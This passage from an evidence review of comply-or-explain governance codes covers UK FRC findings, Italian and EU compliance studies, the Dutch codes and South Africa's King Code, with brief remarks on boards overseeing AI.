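Companies became better at showing which provision they had not followed and where to find the explanation, but not at giving reasons. The fall in specificity came from the smaller companies in the index. The largest hundred did somewhat better, perhaps because more people read their reports. In 2011/12, about one in eight explanations still had fewer than 30 words, which the researchers considered too short to describe the circumstances of a departure from the code.

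Researchers ran 32 company explanations for combining the roles of chair and chief executive through Turnitin, the plagiarism-detection software, to look for copying. Most matches were with the company's own other documents or with the UK code. The sample was small, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

No auditor raised a concern about compliance in either year, although auditors must check compliance with the rule on who sits on the audit committee, which was among the rules that companies broke most often. A few audit reports referred to an out-of-date version of the code. Shrives and Brennan concluded that the auditors' review was largely ceremonial.

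Most departures from the code concerned the independence of non-executives and the membership of committees. Shrives and Brennan suggest that companies keep directors whose expertise they value even after those directors stop counting as independent. This would often be a respectable reason, and a company could state it in two sentences. Shrives and Brennan think companies leave it out because they believe that investors and regulators want compliance and have little interest in explanations.

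In 2012 the FRC wondered whether it was worth trying to improve the explanations of the few companies that still departed from the code. Shrives and Brennan thought non-compliance was more common, citing a 2011 review by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton that found it was significant. They proposed that every company departing from the code should print a table at the start of its governance report, listing the provision, the reason for the departure, how the alternative still secures good governance, and whether the company means to comply later. King V's template for South African companies now includes something similar.

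### What the regulator finds

The FRC reads the annual reports of about a hundred companies each year, and its findings on explanations resemble the academics'. Its February 2021 guidance reported 74 departures and only four high-quality explanations in the latest sample. Sixteen companies had declared a departure from the provision on the chair's independence, and none gave a satisfactory reason. Some companies had not declared their departures, including one whose chair had been on the board for more than 20 years, against a limit of nine. Declared compliance therefore overstates actual compliance, although the FRC has not estimated by how much.

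Declared departures then became much rarer. According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), 73 of 100 companies disclosed at least one in the 2022 review, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes the 2024 fall mainly to one provision of the 2018 code, which asked companies to align executives' pension contributions with the workforce's. Many could not do so at once because of existing contracts, and complied as they moved away from those contracts. By 2025 only three companies in the sample still departed from this provision.

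The pension change was a real one, because it took money from the people running the companies. It also fits the pattern seen after 1992 and after the stricter code of 2003. When the code includes a specific recommendation that outsiders can check, most large companies follow it within a few years. There is no comparison group for the pension change, so some of it might have happened without the code, but executives had an obvious reason not to give up the money voluntarily.

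The writing in annual reports has improved less. FM magazine's *UK FRC*, a report on the 2023 review, describes boilerplate, unexplained departures from the code, and few companies reporting to a consistently high standard. In 2025 the FRC was still asking companies to drop sentences such as "People are central to our success." Eight companies that year had not held an externally run board review within the past three years. One of them, in the FRC's paraphrase, explained only that an anonymous internal questionnaire was enough to produce honest feedback. The FRC would have liked the date of the last external review, the reason for not holding another, and some of the findings. Most companies also described nothing specific that directors had done to promote the culture they said they wanted.

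Departures from the code rose again in the latest review. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) counts 39 companies out of 100 that departed from it, most often over the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and annual reviews of the board's performance. The regulator welcomes this as companies using the code's flexibility, though it still finds their explanations inconsistent. The rise may have other causes, since this was the first review under the 2024 code and the first to assess small companies separately, and small companies departed slightly more often.

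Some companies may also have become more candid. In a statement reposted by the accountancy site caalley, the FRC says that suspicion of departures has led companies to declare full compliance. If that suspicion is easing, more companies will admit to departures they would once have hidden. A rise in declared departures could therefore mean that more companies have stopped complying, or that more are admitting they don't comply.

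The most telling 2026 finding about risk is that reports too often described what the board had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result. In the same sample, 92 companies reported that they were preparing for the new declaration on internal controls. These companies are evidently taking action, but their reports give little indication of whether the controls are getting better.

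### What a corporate failure can show

A simpler argument from the code's sceptics is that companies with respectable governance reports keep collapsing. The usual examples are HBOS, the bank that Lloyds TSB rescued in 2008, and Carillion, the construction and services group that went into liquidation in January 2018. Both were listed in London and had to report against the code.

Such cases show that a company can report good governance and still be badly run. They show little about whether the code reduces the number of failures, because nearly all large companies now follow most of it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 listed companies comply, and that compliance halves the risk of collapse in a given period from 2% to 1%. Nine compliant companies and two others would then fail. More than four-fifths of the failures would be at companies with good governance reports, even though compliance had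 halved the risk.

The same caution applies to evidence in the code's favour. In 1988 one person was both chair and chief executive at 328 of the 500 largest British companies, and most of those companies did not collapse. Morrison prospered for decades without any non-executive directors. Dahya and colleagues recall that newspapers nevertheless blamed the collapses before 1992 on weak boards and on the concentration of power in one person.

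To estimate the code's effect on failures, researchers would need to compare failure rates at similar companies that did and did not comply. The best British studies compare dismissals and profits instead. They also leave out financial companies, so they provide no evidence on banks like HBOS. Banks are among the companies most likely to use AI for decisions about individual customers.

A company's collapse is more useful as evidence of how oversight broke down. Investigators can read board papers and question directors to establish what the non-executives knew and when. An annual report contains almost none of this. Investigators might find, for instance, that a risk committee met regularly but never received the figures it needed. That finding would not show how many surviving companies have a committee in the same position.

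## What do studies of codes in EU countries find?

Most listed companies in EU countries declare that they follow their national code. Researchers who checked these declarations found much weaker compliance, and most companies that admitted departing from the code did not properly explain why. The clearest evidence comes from Italy, where researchers can compare declared and actual compliance with the same recommendations in the same year.

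### Declared and actual compliance in Italy

Families control most Italian listed companies, which puts the other shareholders at risk. A family could, for example, make the company buy a building from another family business at an inflated price. Such deals between a company and its insiders are called related-party transactions. The Italian code asked boards to adopt a procedure for approving them, to decide on the significant ones themselves, and to plan for cases where a director has a personal interest.

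Assonime, the association of Italian listed companies, reviewed the companies' reports for 2007. It found that 250 of 291 companies, or 85.9%, had adopted a procedure in line with the code and described it. Bianchi, Ciavarella and colleagues (2010), in *Comply or explain? Investor protection through Corporate Governance Codes*, read the reports for the same year to see how good the procedures were. They scored 236 companies out of five on an indicator they called CoRe, short for "Compliance on Related party transactions":

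| Part of the procedure | Full marks | Part marks |
|---|---|---|
| Which deals it covers | 2 for a numerical threshold with no exemption for routine business | 1 for a threshold that exempts routine business, 0.5 for covering routine business without a threshold |
| Opinion from the audit committee before the deal | 1 if compulsory | 0.5 if optional |
| Advice from independent experts | 1 if independent directors choose them | 0.5 if the whole board chooses them |
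| Directors with a personal interest | 1 if they must abstain or leave | 0.75 if the board must vote unanimously, 0.5 if abstaining is optional |

The average score was 1.76. The researchers counted a company as actually compliant if it scored more than 2, and only 77 companies (32.6%) did. The share was higher among financial companies (47%) and the largest companies (44%). But 95% of the largest companies had declared compliance, so the gap was about 50 percentage points even among them.

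Part of the gap comes from the passing score the researchers chose. The practices in the last three rows of the table appeared in the code's commentary, as examples of what a company might do, and companies were expected to comply only with the main text. Suppose a company made interested directors leave the room, let the board choose the experts and made the audit committee's opinion optional, but set no numerical threshold and exempted routine business. It would score exactly 2 and fail, although it could honestly declare that it had a procedure. A lower passing score would have narrowed the gap, but the procedures would still have been weak. The average company earned only about a third of the available marks, both for identifying deals and for approving them.

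The researchers worked for Consob, the Italian market regulator, which was then drafting binding rules on these transactions. This may have made them more willing than Assonime to find fault with a voluntary code, but they published their scoring rules for others to judge.

The indicator also covers only the rules that companies said they had adopted, and the researchers did not observe how any company handled an actual deal. Still, the study shows that a general declaration can hide differences between procedures. All 250 companies could say they had a procedure, whether it required an independent opinion or only allowed one. The procedures that companies report for approving AI systems could differ just as much.

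### Which Italian companies had better procedures

Bianchi and colleagues also found that companies scored higher if independent directors formed a majority of the audit committee, but the number of independent directors on the whole board made no difference. Scores tended to be higher where minority shareholders had appointed directors, though only 26 companies had such directors and the result did not hold in every version of the analysis.

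Companies scored higher if institutional investors attended the annual general meeting, and the link was stronger for foreign investors than for Italian ones. Large institutional shareholdings alone had no detectable effect. Investors might prefer to attend meetings at companies that are already well run, so the researchers repeated the analysis with attendance in 2005, before the code's recommendations on these deals changed. Foreign attendance still predicted better procedures, but Italian attendance no longer did. This makes it less likely that good procedures attracted the investors, although foreign investors may have favoured the same well-run companies for years.

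Companies in pyramids scored lower. In a pyramid, a shareholder controls one company, which controls another, and so on, so the shareholder can control the last company while owning little of its capital. Such an owner gains the most from an unfair deal, because other people bear most of the loss. Companies that limited outsiders' power in other ways, by capping votes or issuing shares without votes, scored higher in most versions of the analysis. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that these companies felt a need to reassure investors. Family control itself made no clear difference.

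These results suggest that a code works better where someone other than the controlling shareholder has the power and motive to monitor the board. Lepore, Pisano and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion about disclosure in *The myth of the “good governance code”*, a study of 75 non-financial companies listed in Italy in 2016. Most complied with the code and said so, but those that departed from it did not adequately explain why. Disclosure was worse where ownership was more concentrated, and better where the larger shareholders held more equal stakes and could check one another.

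### Box-ticking at Italian banks

Daniela Venanzi of Roma Tre University looked for the same gap more recently. In *Real compliance with the Corporate Governance Code or box-ticking?*, she read the 2022 governance reports of 23 Italian listed financial companies, mostly banks. Thirteen were "champions", chosen mainly for ranking highly on a well-known Italian index of governance quality. Venanzi asked whether the companies' independent directors were really independent and whether directors received information in time for board meetings.

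Nearly all the companies had enough directors whom they classed as independent, but there were weaknesses in how they decided who qualified. The code asks boards to set criteria in advance for when a business relationship is significant enough to compromise a director's independence. Many companies measured the relationship against their own revenue or assets, so a large bank could treat fees as trivial even if they made up most of a director's income. Few companies showed how they had applied their criteria to particular directors.

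The code also treats nine years on the board as a threat to independence. Companies rarely mentioned this limit, so readers had to work out each director's length of service from the date of first appointment. Two companies printed directors' dates of birth instead of their appointment dates.

On average, companies committed to sending directors their papers two or three days before a meeting, except on urgent matters. Some did not report whether they had done so. Two companies acknowledged exceptions, including for the strategic plan, annual results and major transactions, which are the subjects directors most need time to prepare for. A board judging the risks of an AI system would also need its papers in time.

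Companies almost never declared these shortcomings as departures from the code. Some didn't mention them, and others described them in a way that looked like compliance. The sample is small, the findings rest on one researcher's reading of the reports, and Venanzi describes the work as a pilot study without statistical significance. Like Bianchi and colleagues, Venanzi worked from what companies published and did not observe their boards. But if companies with high governance scores have these weaknesses, the scores are a poor guide to how their boards work.

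### The 2009 study of explanations across the EU

The broadest evidence on how companies explain departures from governance codes comes from *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance* (2009). RiskMetrics, a firm that rated companies' governance, carried out the study with several partners for the European Commission. The researchers assessed how far 270 listed companies in 18 member states complied with their national codes and how well they explained departures. They also surveyed business associations, directors' institutes and shareholders.

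Sturm (2016), in *Corporate Governance in the EU and U.S.*, sets out the results. Of the companies, 94% referred to a code in their annual reports, 86% gave the information that comply or explain requires, and 77% declared at least one departure. The researchers sorted the explanations into five groups:

- 34% were specific, meaning that they referred to the company's own situation
- 5% were transitional, because the company meant to end the departure later
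- 26% were limited, giving some further information but no reason
- 19% were general, expressing disagreement with the recommendation without referring to the company's situation
- 16% were invalid, because the company declared a departure and explained nothing

The last three groups make up 61% of the total. In a consultation paper two years later, the European Commission concluded that companies had not explained themselves sufficiently in over 60% of cases. It blamed many of the poor explanations on misunderstandings about what an explanation should contain, so it proposed telling companies more precisely what to write. It also suggested that regulators or stock exchanges check whether explanations were informative, without judging the business decision behind them.

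Companies gave their worst explanations for departing from the codes on directors' pay, and their best for departing on auditing. In the survey, investors said that disclosure was poorest on risk and pay. Companies and directors thought the codes had helped most with how boards functioned and least with risk management. The survey answers are opinions from people with an interest in the codes, but they fit the British evidence, which is stronger for changes in board structure than for the control of particular risks.

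The comparisons between countries are less reliable. The study covered 270 companies in 18 countries, an average of only 15 per country. It found no invalid explanations in the UK, whereas Arcot and colleagues, with a much larger British sample, found that companies gave no reason for 17% of departures. Hungarian companies explained the most departures and wrote the least informative explanations. They reported on each provision of their code, while British and German companies mostly reported on the code as a whole. Sturm infers that reporting on each provision encourages box-ticking. Three countries are too few to support this, and Hungarian companies also differed from British ones in other ways, such as how long they had worked with a code.

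### The 2014 recommendation

In April 2014 the Commission adopted a recommendation, which does not bind companies or governments. The European Commission's *On the quality of corporate governance reporting (‘comply or explain’)* (2014) asks a company to cover five points for each departure:

- how it has departed from the code
- why it has done so
- how it took the decision
- when it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary
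- what it does instead, and how this achieves the aim of the recommendation or of the code

The third point is the most unusual because it requires more than a better-written reason. A company has to describe how it decided to depart from the code, so a board that never discussed the departure would have to admit that or invent a discussion.

The recommendation also calls for efficient monitoring of company reports, but "within the framework of the existing monitoring arrangements". *Corporate Governance Compliance and Monitoring Systems across the EU*, a report written soon afterwards by ecoDa, the European association of directors' institutes, covers the member states and Norway. Nearly a third of these countries had not set up any monitoring of their code, and only fifteen had anyone analysing what the governance reports contained.

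There are few signs that the recommendation made much difference. The Commission had already seen gradual improvement before it made the recommendation. In Italy, Lepore and colleagues still found inadequate explanations in 2016, and Venanzi found undeclared departures in the reports for 2022. In Belgium, the directors' institute GUBERNA regularly reviews companies' use of the code. Its *About the monitoring studies* reports that, in the 2023 review, companies largely complied and explained departures in only a small number of cases. This could mean that the code suits Belgian companies well, or that they find it easier to comply than to explain.

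### Why British and German companies explained themselves differently

Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009), in *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'*, compared companies' explanations in the UK and Germany. They analysed statements published in 2006 by the 130 largest companies listed in London and 130 in Frankfurt, excluding three companies without usable statements. The companies declared 708 departures from the codes. In the UK, 67 of 129 companies declared full compliance, compared with 18 of 128 in Germany.

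This contrast exaggerates the difference between German and British companies. The German code had 82 recommendations and the British one 48, so a German company had more chances to depart from one. The average German company departed from 4.4 recommendations and the average British company from 1.1, or roughly 5% and 2% of each code. The German companies were also much smaller. Among the 30 in Germany's leading share index, which were closer in size to the British ones, 40% declared full compliance, compared with 52% of the whole British sample. Only one of the 49 smallest German companies declared full compliance. The German code was also only four years old, while British companies had been subject to one for more than a decade.

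To see how companies used the option to explain, the researchers built a taxonomy from the statements themselves. The table simplifies it and shows how often each kind of explanation occurred:

| What the company wrote | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Declared the departure and gave no reason | 15% | 39% |
| Described its alternative arrangement but gave no reason | 17% | 8% |
| Gave an "empty" reason with no content | 9% | 9% |
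| Objected to the recommendation in principle | 7% | 19% |
| Gave a reason tied to its situation, such as its size or a recent change | 52% | 22% |
| Cited a general problem or conflict with the law, or was unclear | 1% | 3% |

CeWe Color, a German photo company, explained one departure from the code by saying it wished to maintain its existing practice, which does not explain why it preferred that practice. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, objected in principle to publishing each manager's pay, arguing that this would make it harder to base pay on individual performance and responsibility. Many smaller German companies gave a reason specific to their situation, saying they saw no point in setting up committees when their supervisory boards had only three members.

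Comply or explain exists for cases like the three-member board. An objection in principle would apply to every company, so it is really a criticism of the code. Seidl and colleagues think such objections can still help the people who write codes. For example, British companies persistently refused to keep their chairs off the remuneration committee, and the code eventually changed to let chairs sit on it.

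German companies departed from the code most often where following it would have left their directors with less money or privacy. More than half did not publish each manager's pay. Over 40% did not follow the recommendation that directors should bear part of any loss covered by the insurance the company buys for them. Some companies argued that this rule was counterproductive or out of line with international practice. They may have believed this, but the directors who approved the explanation also had a financial interest in avoiding the rule.

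Many German companies gave no reason partly because the law at the time did not require one. Only the code itself asked for explanations.

Seidl and colleagues did not check whether companies that declared compliance actually complied, and they note that companies' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Undeclared departures, like those the FRC found in Britain, would make the true compliance rates lower than the declared ones in both countries, and the study does not show whether the gap would be larger in one country than in the other.

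### The Netherlands before and after a legal duty

The Netherlands tried a purely voluntary code before adopting one with a legal reporting duty. The Peters Committee published its recommendations in the 1990s, and no one had the power to enforce them. According to the summary by Bianchi and colleagues, De Jong and colleagues (2005) found that the code changed neither companies' governance nor the relationship between governance and company value. Investors were sceptical of the code, probably because companies could ignore it without consequence.

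Its successor, the Tabaksblat Code, came with a legal duty to report against it. By 2007 the code's monitoring committee was reporting 95% adherence. But Hooghiemstra and van Ees (2011) found that Dutch companies' explanations for departing from the code tended to be uniform, whereas one would expect them to vary if each company were adapting the code to its own needs. *‘Comply or explain’ in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK* (2014) also describes explanations as insufficient.

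The Dutch evidence is too weak to show that the legal duty made the difference between a code that companies ignored and one they followed. De Jong and colleagues studied how companies were governed and what they were worth, whereas the 95% figure counts adherence in a box-ticking review. Nobody applied the same measure before and after the duty began. The two kinds of measure can differ widely, as in Italy, where companies also declared around 95% compliance with their code as a whole. The Dutch case supports a narrower conclusion, that a code without a duty to report can leave companies unchanged, and that a duty to report can produce high declared compliance without thoughtful explanations.

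### Why results differ between countries

Ownership is probably the most important difference. The 2009 study found that 80% of its companies had at least one important shareholder, defined as one with at least 10% of the capital or with special rights. This weakens the shareholder pressure that comply or explain depends on. A controlling shareholder usually has a seat on the board and does not need the report, and the other shareholders cannot outvote it. The Commission acknowledged in its consultation paper that the mechanism may be much less effective in such companies.

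Seidl and colleagues make a similar point about Germany, where many of the smaller listed companies are family firms that depend less on the stock market and may value privacy over disclosure. The Italian findings show that a code can still be useful when one owner controls the company. Procedures were better where outside investors attended meetings, and worse where an ownership pyramid gave the controlling owner more to gain from abuse. A country that copies the British code but lacks Britain's pattern of ownership should therefore expect less from it, unless it also strengthens minority shareholders' position.

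The legal basis of the reporting duty also matters, but a statute is not always stronger than a stock exchange rule. Germany put its duty in company law, yet German companies gave fewer reasons for departing from the code than UK companies did under listing rules, because the German statute did not require any. France long avoided a legal duty. Fasterling and Duhamel (2009) describe how it then did the minimum to implement the EU directive, leaving companies free not to apply any code.

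The effect of monitoring bodies is harder to identify. At the time of the 2009 study, the UK regulator checked only that companies had published a statement, yet British explanations were among the best in the EU. German authorities also assessed how informative the statements were, but published the results without naming individual companies. The UK's advantage therefore seems to come more from its investors and longer experience than from official checks.

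Reported compliance also depends on who monitors it. Bianchi and colleagues note that reviews that recorded the compliance companies declared reported 84% in Germany and nearly 80% in Belgium, while regulators that looked more closely reported nearly 75% in Spain and 58% in Portugal. The codes and companies also differ, so the method explains only part of the gap. In Italy, associations of listed companies and other businesses dominate the committee that writes the code and monitors compliance, which Venanzi regards as a potential conflict of interest. Assonime, the source of the 86% figure, is one of those associations.

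## What has South Africa's King Code changed?

The King Code has clearly changed what South African listed companies report, but there is less evidence that it has changed how they are run. Companies that complied more with the code were worth slightly more, though probably in part because successful companies comply more. Under King IV, the fourth edition, all 40 large companies in one study declared that they applied every principle, including the one on technology, so readers cannot use these declarations to identify which companies govern technology well.

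### From "comply or explain" to "apply and explain"

The first two editions of the King Code, published in 1994 and 2002, used "comply or explain". King III replaced this with "apply or explain" in 2009, according to ACCA (2016), an international accountancy body. A board could still depart from a recommendation if it explained why. Janse van Vuuren (2020), in *The Disclosure of Corporate Governance*, writes that the drafters wanted boards to choose practices that suited their business instead of mindlessly following every recommendation.

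Many companies instead treated King III as a checklist. Janse van Vuuren suggests that its 75 principles were too many for companies to put into practice and monitor. Richard Foster, a governance adviser who works with the Institute of Directors, told IT-Online that the rule had unintentionally allowed a tick-box approach. Mervyn King, the retired judge who led the drafting, was alarmed that companies treated the code as a cost of doing business, according to Tonight's *Why King IV’s ‘apply and explain’ is so important* (2019).

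The "apply or explain" rule was part of the problem. A company that claimed to apply a principle did not have to explain anything, so the easiest report was one that claimed to apply all 75. King IV, published in 2016, changed the rule to "apply and explain". It cut the principles to 17, assumed that every company applied them, and asked each company to explain how. NHBRC's *King IV Summary* (2016), written for South Africa's regulator of house builders, says companies should disclose the effect of their practices rather than which practices they had adopted.

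This change made departures harder to see, because King IV did not require companies to disclose whether they had adopted each recommended practice. Its principles were also very general. The first was that the board should lead ethically and effectively, and a board is unlikely to report that it doesn't. In *The King is dead, long live the King*, the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr argued that this generality made the new rule much the same as the old one. Janse van Vuuren warned that companies would respond with generic and biased reports.

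The reports also became longer. Botha (2019) complained in *King IV code change favours quantity over quality* that companies were releasing so much information that it hid governance problems. King V, the current edition, keeps "apply and explain" but makes companies list the practices they have not adopted. This restores some of the information that readers lost under King IV.

### How the code is enforced

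The code is voluntary, so its force comes mainly from the JSE's listing rules. At the time of King III, these rules required listed companies to disclose how far they complied with the code and give reasons where they did not (Tshipa, Brummer and colleagues, 2018, *The impact of flexible corporate governance disclosures on value relevance*). The exchange simplified its rulebook in January 2026 but kept the duty to adopt and apply the code, according to Forvis Mazars' *King V Code*. Ntim (discussed below) noted that South Africa enforced its listing rules weakly in the 2000s.

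The law gives the code some further weight, although the code itself is voluntary. Parliament put most of King II's principles into the Companies Act of 2008, according to Janse van Vuuren. The law firm Webber Wentzel writes in *King V launched in South Africa* that courts treat King's recommendations as part of generally accepted practice when deciding what standard directors should meet. A director who ignored the code's advice on AI could therefore have to justify that in court.

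### Compliance and company value

Magang (2012), in *Culture and Corporate Governance in South Africa*, found that companies' compliance with the King Code rose substantially between 2002 and 2008 and was lowest on sustainability reporting.

*Voluntary corporate governance disclosures by post-Apartheid South African corporations* (Ntim, Opong and colleagues, 2012) measured compliance by turning King II into a list of 50 provisions and applying it to the annual reports of 169 companies for 2002 to 2006. *Corporate Governance, Affirmative Action and Firm Value in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Ntim, 2013) used a list of the same length to test whether companies that complied more were worth more. A company earned a point for each provision its annual report disclosed, so the score measures formal compliance. Scores averaged 61% and ranged from 6% to 98%.

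Ntim compared each score with the company's value a year later, measured by Tobin's Q. This ratio is the market value of a company's shares plus the book value of its liabilities, divided by the book value of its assets. It averaged 1.56, so investors valued the average company at 56% more than the book value of its assets.

Companies with higher compliance scores had higher ratios. Ntim calculated that a company whose score rose from 61% to 80% could expect its ratio to rise from 1.56 to 1.65, or about 6%. This looks slightly too high, because in the underlying estimate each extra percentage point of compliance goes with a rise of 0.003 in the ratio. At that rate, 19 points would add 0.057, or about 4% of 1.56. A second estimate, which allows for company size, growth and other factors, gives about 5%. Compliance on its own accounted for only 4% of the variation in value between companies.

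The link also ran the other way, since more highly valued companies complied more. A profitable company can more easily afford extra directors, internal auditors and people to write its report. It may also want to attract investors who look for compliance, or have less to hide. Ntim tried to separate the two directions with a statistical method that estimates them together, and higher compliance still went with higher value. But this method needs a factor that affects compliance and has no other connection with value. Few company characteristics do, so the result does not establish that the code made companies more valuable.

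The sample may also make the code look better than it is. Ntim started from the 291 non-financial companies listed at the end of 2007 and dropped 122 with missing data. Companies that had collapsed or left the exchange before then are absent.

Nine of the 50 provisions dealt with matters such as black economic empowerment, employment equity and HIV/Aids. Companies complied with 69% of these on average, more than with the code as a whole. Ntim points out that statutes backed some of them and that companies usually had to meet empowerment targets to win government and mining contracts. Companies therefore had reasons to comply other than the code. When Ntim tested the nine provisions and the other 41 together, only the 41 had a detectable link with company value.

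Much as in Italy, companies with large controlling shareholders scored lower, and those with more institutional investors scored higher. In an earlier study of the same number of companies, *The King Reports, Independent Non-Executive Directors and Firm Valuation*, Ntim (2011) found that independent directors were associated with higher firm value, but non-executives in general were not. A company that appoints non-executives with ties to its managers may formally comply with the code and gain little.

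Later research casts doubt on a single average effect of governance on financial performance. Tshipa, Brummer and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of industry nuances on the relationship between corporate governance*, followed 90 companies in the five largest industries from 2002 to 2014 (1,170 yearly observations). The link between governance and financial performance differed between industries, and between stable and unstable economic periods. They concluded that companies should choose the governance that suits them instead of adopting as much as possible, and questioned whether King IV was right to end "apply or explain".

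Their study of accounting figures, covering the same years, is more favourable to the code's structural recommendations. Share prices reflected reported earnings more closely at companies that had a separate chair and chief executive, more independent directors and the main board committees. Investors may have trusted these companies' earnings figures more. But all the companies in these studies were subject to the code, so the studies cannot show what the companies would have done without it.

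### Integrated reports: better decisions or ceremony?

King III also asked companies to publish an integrated report, a single document covering their finances, governance and effects on society and the environment. From March 2010 the JSE's rules required listed companies to produce one or explain why not. Surveys by the accountancy firm KPMG found that 97% did so in 2011 and 98% in 2013, according to an early version of *The Economic Consequences Associated with Integrated Report Quality* by Barth, Cahan and colleagues. South Africa was then the only country with such a rule, so the rule almost certainly caused the reports.

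In the final version of that study, Barth and colleagues examined whether companies with better reports are also better run. To measure report quality, they used scores that University of Cape Town professors gave for EY's annual reporting awards, which cover the 100 largest companies on the exchange.

Companies with better reports had higher market values and shares that were easier to trade. They later generated more cash from their operations, and their investment was closer to the level their prospects seemed to justify, with less spending on poor projects and fewer good ones missed. Barth and colleagues call these "real effects", meaning changes inside the company rather than in what investors know about it.

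Two other results support this reading. In a summary for IFAC, the international accountants' federation, Barth and colleagues report that better reports were not associated with more accurate analysts' share price forecasts or a lower cost of capital. If the reports had helped mainly by informing investors, we would expect at least one of these effects. Barth and colleagues think that preparing a good report makes managers consider the business as a whole, and so make better decisions.

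Good managers may also both make better decisions and write better reports. The early version of the study partly addressed this by looking at changes over time. Companies whose reports improved tended to earn higher returns on their assets the following year. This rules out permanent differences between companies as the explanation, but a new management team could still have improved both the business and the report.

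Ahmed Haji and Anifowose (2016), in *The trend of integrated reporting practice in South Africa*, took a less favourable view, judging the practice largely ceremonial, something companies did to appear legitimate. They marked 246 reports by large companies, from 2011 to 2013, against a checklist based on the reporting guidelines. They reached this view even though the reports covered more each year and improved in quality, including in how well they connected different kinds of information. Du Toit, van Zyl and Schutte (2017), in *Integrated reporting by South African companies*, similarly describe reports that leave out some social, environmental and ethical information and repeat the rest.

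These findings conflict less than they seem to. Barth and colleagues ranked companies against one another, while Ahmed Haji and Anifowose judged the reports as a whole against a standard. Most reports could be ceremonial even if the better ones came from better-run companies. The two teams disagree about what reporting does inside a company, but neither observed managers at work. Ahmed Haji and Anifowose urged academics to work with companies on how integrated reporting should work internally.

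The same uncertainty would apply to reports on AI. If companies with detailed AI disclosures had fewer failures, investors could use the disclosures to choose between companies. But requiring every company to write such disclosures might not reduce failures.

### What companies reported about technology

King IV's Principle 12, the nearest local precedent for King V's principle on AI, said that the board should govern technology and information in a way that supports the organisation's objectives. Janse van Vuuren read the latest annual reports of 40 of the largest companies with a main listing in Johannesburg, all published since King IV took effect in April 2017. All 40 companies disclosed that they complied with Principle 12 and with every other principle that applied to them.

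The companies came from various industries, and it is unlikely that all of them governed technology well. Their reports differed in detail, but King IV set no minimum, and Janse van Vuuren did not examine the practices under each principle. *Analysing South Africa’s King IV Report on Achieving Sustainable Development Goals*, a study of 22 leading companies, also found high declared compliance but incomplete disclosure.

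Researchers' governance scores can also leave out technology. Naidu, McCullough and Peerbhai (2024), in *Towards better governance*, built an index from 20 provisions of King II, III and IV and applied it to 266 companies from 2004 to 2021. They criticised earlier South African indices for small samples and missing reliability tests, and their own index passed such tests, but none of its 20 items concerns technology. Its four items on risk record whether a company has a risk committee, discloses the risks it faces, says how it will manage them, and describes its internal controls. A company could earn all four points even if its controls didn't work. The item on internal controls was also only weakly related to the rest of the index, so whether a company describes its controls is a weak indicator of how it does on other governance matters.

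### Steinhoff

Steinhoff, an international furniture and household goods retailer, was among the ten largest companies on the JSE before it collapsed. Its annual report for the year to September 2016 set out to show that its businesses were "managed responsibly and in a sustainable manner". According to research that Janse van Vuuren cites, Steinhoff appeared to have always complied with the listing requirements. In December 2017 the company disclosed accounting irregularities and its chief executive resigned. Steinhoff lost nearly 85% of its market value.

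A board can follow every recommended procedure and still approve misleading accounts if managers give it false figures. The company's statement of compliance can list its committees, its independent directors and the number of times they met without showing whether those figures were true. A board overseeing AI faces a similar problem, because it depends on managers to tell it how often a system fails and whom it harms.

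Steinhoff is an imperfect test of the King Code, however. Its parent was by then a Dutch company with its main listing in Frankfurt, so the King Code was not the main code that applied to it. Its last report before the collapse also predates King IV, so the case cannot show whether "apply and explain" would have revealed more. Janse van Vuuren treats continuing corporate failures as a sign that companies still tick boxes. But, as with HBOS and Carillion, collapses alone cannot show this, and the study did not compare failure rates.

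### King V's first year

There is very little evidence about King V's effects, and Parmi Natesan of the Institute of Directors, which is the code's custodian, thinks it is too early to judge them. She told JSE Magazine that governance changes take time to become part of how an organisation works, and longer to affect results. She expects the first meaningful evidence when companies publish their disclosures for 2026.

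Natesan thinks one of the first effects of King V may be more consistent and comparable reports, not a change in how companies govern themselves. She says early adopters used its reporting template in different but equally valid ways. This shows that the template leaves room for choice, but it does not show that boards have changed what they do.

The template also includes a new kind of statement in which, according to Webber Wentzel, the board must conclude whether the company's governance has achieved four outcomes: an ethical culture, performance and value creation, conformance and prudent control, and legitimacy. Few boards are likely to conclude that it has not, just as none of the 40 companies under King IV reported failing to apply a principle.

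The list of practices a company has not adopted should be more informative. Researchers could repeat Janse van Vuuren's study on the 2026 reports and count how many large companies list exceptions and how many of those exceptions concern AI. If almost no companies listed exceptions, that would suggest they were still reporting what they thought readers wanted to see.

*King V is not a rulebook* (Joffe and Balyamujura, 2026), by two lawyers at the firm ENS, describes how stakeholders already press companies to adopt identical practices even though the code allows them to choose. The FRC has found much the same in the UK.

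Many boards may also lack the AI literacy or governance mechanisms to carry out their responsibilities, Xitshembhiso Russel Mulamula, who wrote a doctoral thesis on boards and AI ethics, told JSE Magazine. Mervyn King has suggested that boards set up committees on generative AI tools, similar to audit committees, partly to help directors recognise AI-generated material in the papers managers give them.

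## Do shareholders hold boards to what they report?

Shareholders hold boards to the parts of a code that they can check quickly, such as whether the chair is also the chief executive. They seldom challenge weak explanations, and they press hardest after disappointing results. The comply-or-explain system still depends on them. As Keay (2014) points out in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, no UK regulator decides whether a company's explanation is good enough. Only shareholders and the market can penalise a company for a bad one.

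Shareholders have limited options. A small investor can sell its shares, but Keay notes that one with a large block might take a substantial loss by selling. A shareholder who stays and objects has little influence without a big stake or a coalition. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf needs a court's permission, which is hard to get.

### What investors react to

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *"Comply or Explain"*, studied companies among the hundred largest in London that departed from the code year after year. Investors' tolerance appeared to depend on the share price. MacNeil and Li thought investors relied on it because judging whether a company's arrangements are better than the code's is much harder. They called this "comply or perform".

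The evidence is a correlation within a small group of companies. Successful companies may also be bolder about ignoring the code because they expect no criticism, as the legal scholar Reddy points out in *Thinking Outside the Box*. But these companies would still be counting on investors to look at their results instead of their reasons for ignoring the code. The supermarket chain Morrison is consistent with this, since its shareholders demanded non-executive directors only after its profit warnings.

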